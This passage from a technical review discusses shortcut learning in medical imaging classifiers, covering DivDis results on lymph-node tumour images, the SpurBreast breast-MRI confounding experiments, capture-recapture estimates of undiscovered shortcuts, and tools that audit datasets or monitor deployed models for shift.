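The error audit that revealed the chest drains falls between the two approaches. The radiologist did not need to suspect drains in advance, but did need labelled errors and enough training to recognise what the errors had in common.

### Tumour images from a new hospital

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Camelyon17, the lymph-node images that Ginsberg and colleagues also used to test the Detectron. The task is to detect tumours in images from a hospital that contributed none of the 455,954 labelled images. DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, with a spread of 1.8 points. Of the five other methods listed, NoisyStudent did best, at 86.7% with a spread of 1.7 points, and the other four scored between 67.7% and 77.9%.

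DivDis made about 28% fewer errors than NoisyStudent. However, DivDis by default also uses 16 target labels, and Lee and colleagues took the other methods' results from an earlier benchmark. A fairer control would be to train two ordinary networks and use the same 16 labels to pick the better one.

It is unclear whether this shift involves rival concepts. The new hospital's images have higher contrast, and the two heads might only differ in how they handle it. But if dark staining was correlated with tumours at the original hospitals, one head might have learned "dark tissue" and the other "abnormal cells", which would be concept ambiguity. Lee and colleagues attribute the ambiguity to differences in how hospitals collect data, which is compatible with both explanations. Accuracy does not distinguish these explanations. A pathologist could examine the images on which the heads disagree, and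 researchers could change the staining digitally to see whether only one head's predictions change.

### Planted shortcuts in real scans

In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) combined real medical images with controlled confounding. They started from breast MRI scans of more than 900 cancer patients and trained networks to distinguish slices with a tumour from slices without one. For each experiment, they made one property match the label in the training data. For example, every slice with a tumour came from a 1.5-tesla scanner and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. The validation data had the same confounding, but the data from the 150 test patients did not.

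The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, in that order.

| Property that matched the label | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (400 training patients) | 75, 76 | 77, 81 |
| Magnetic field strength | 99, 99 | 52, 55 |
| Image flipped vertically | 100, 100 | 52, 52 |
| Ethnicity | 85, 81 | 72, 71 |
| Menopause | 85, 71 | 71, 69 |
| Type of surgery | 70, 75 | 74, 77 |

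Field strength and flipping reduced test accuracy almost to chance, and ten repetitions with different patients gave similar results. The other properties reduced accuracy much less, although they matched the label just as completely. A patient's ethnicity or planned surgery is probably hard to recognise from a single slice, so the tumour remains the easier signal. Some of the smaller drops may also come from having less data, since the ethnicity experiment used 4,974 training images, compared with 19,252 for the unconfounded one in the table.

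The field-strength result also shows a limit of human inspection, since Won and colleagues report that people cannot distinguish the two kinds of scan by eye. If two heads disagreed about a tumour on a 3-tesla scan, a radiologist could help choose the better head by labelling the slice, but might never discover from the image what the other head had learned. The scanner's records would be more useful for that.

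Won and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on these splits. The same data would be a good test of disagreement-based detectors, because the records describe more than 100 properties of the patients and scans. Researchers could confound one property and use others to select slices that are novel but not ambiguous.

### Which cases get counted

The drains and side markers are evidence that networks use shortcuts in natural data, but they are poor evidence of how common such shortcuts are, because we know only about the ones somebody noticed. Researchers found both after training, in public datasets that anyone could audit. A shortcut that still works at every hospital tested, or that affects only a rare group of patients, could easily go unnoticed. We therefore cannot calculate what share of real ambiguities any detector would catch.

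Independent audits of the same dataset could give a rough estimate of how many shortcuts it contains. If one team found six shortcuts, another found five, and three were the same, the standard capture-recapture formula would put the total at 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, two of which neither team had found. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to find the obvious shortcuts.

### Monitoring in use

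Some tools check medical datasets before anyone deploys a model. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes AutoQC, which summarises a collection of X-rays and suggests images for people to review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each respond to one chosen property, such as sharpness. If such a network can separate positive from negative images, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular early COVID-19 dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated. Like a stress test, it can find only the shortcuts that someone thought to check for.

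Novelty detectors can run after deployment, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that they struggle with subtle changes in how a hospital takes its images, which can lower accuracy without triggering an alarm. Detectron and D3M are closer to what a hospital would need, although harder images or new equipment could also trigger their alarms. None of these works surveys the systems that hospitals and companies use, so they do not show whether anyone was monitoring a deployed model for concept ambiguity, as opposed to drift or novelty, in 2025 or 2026.
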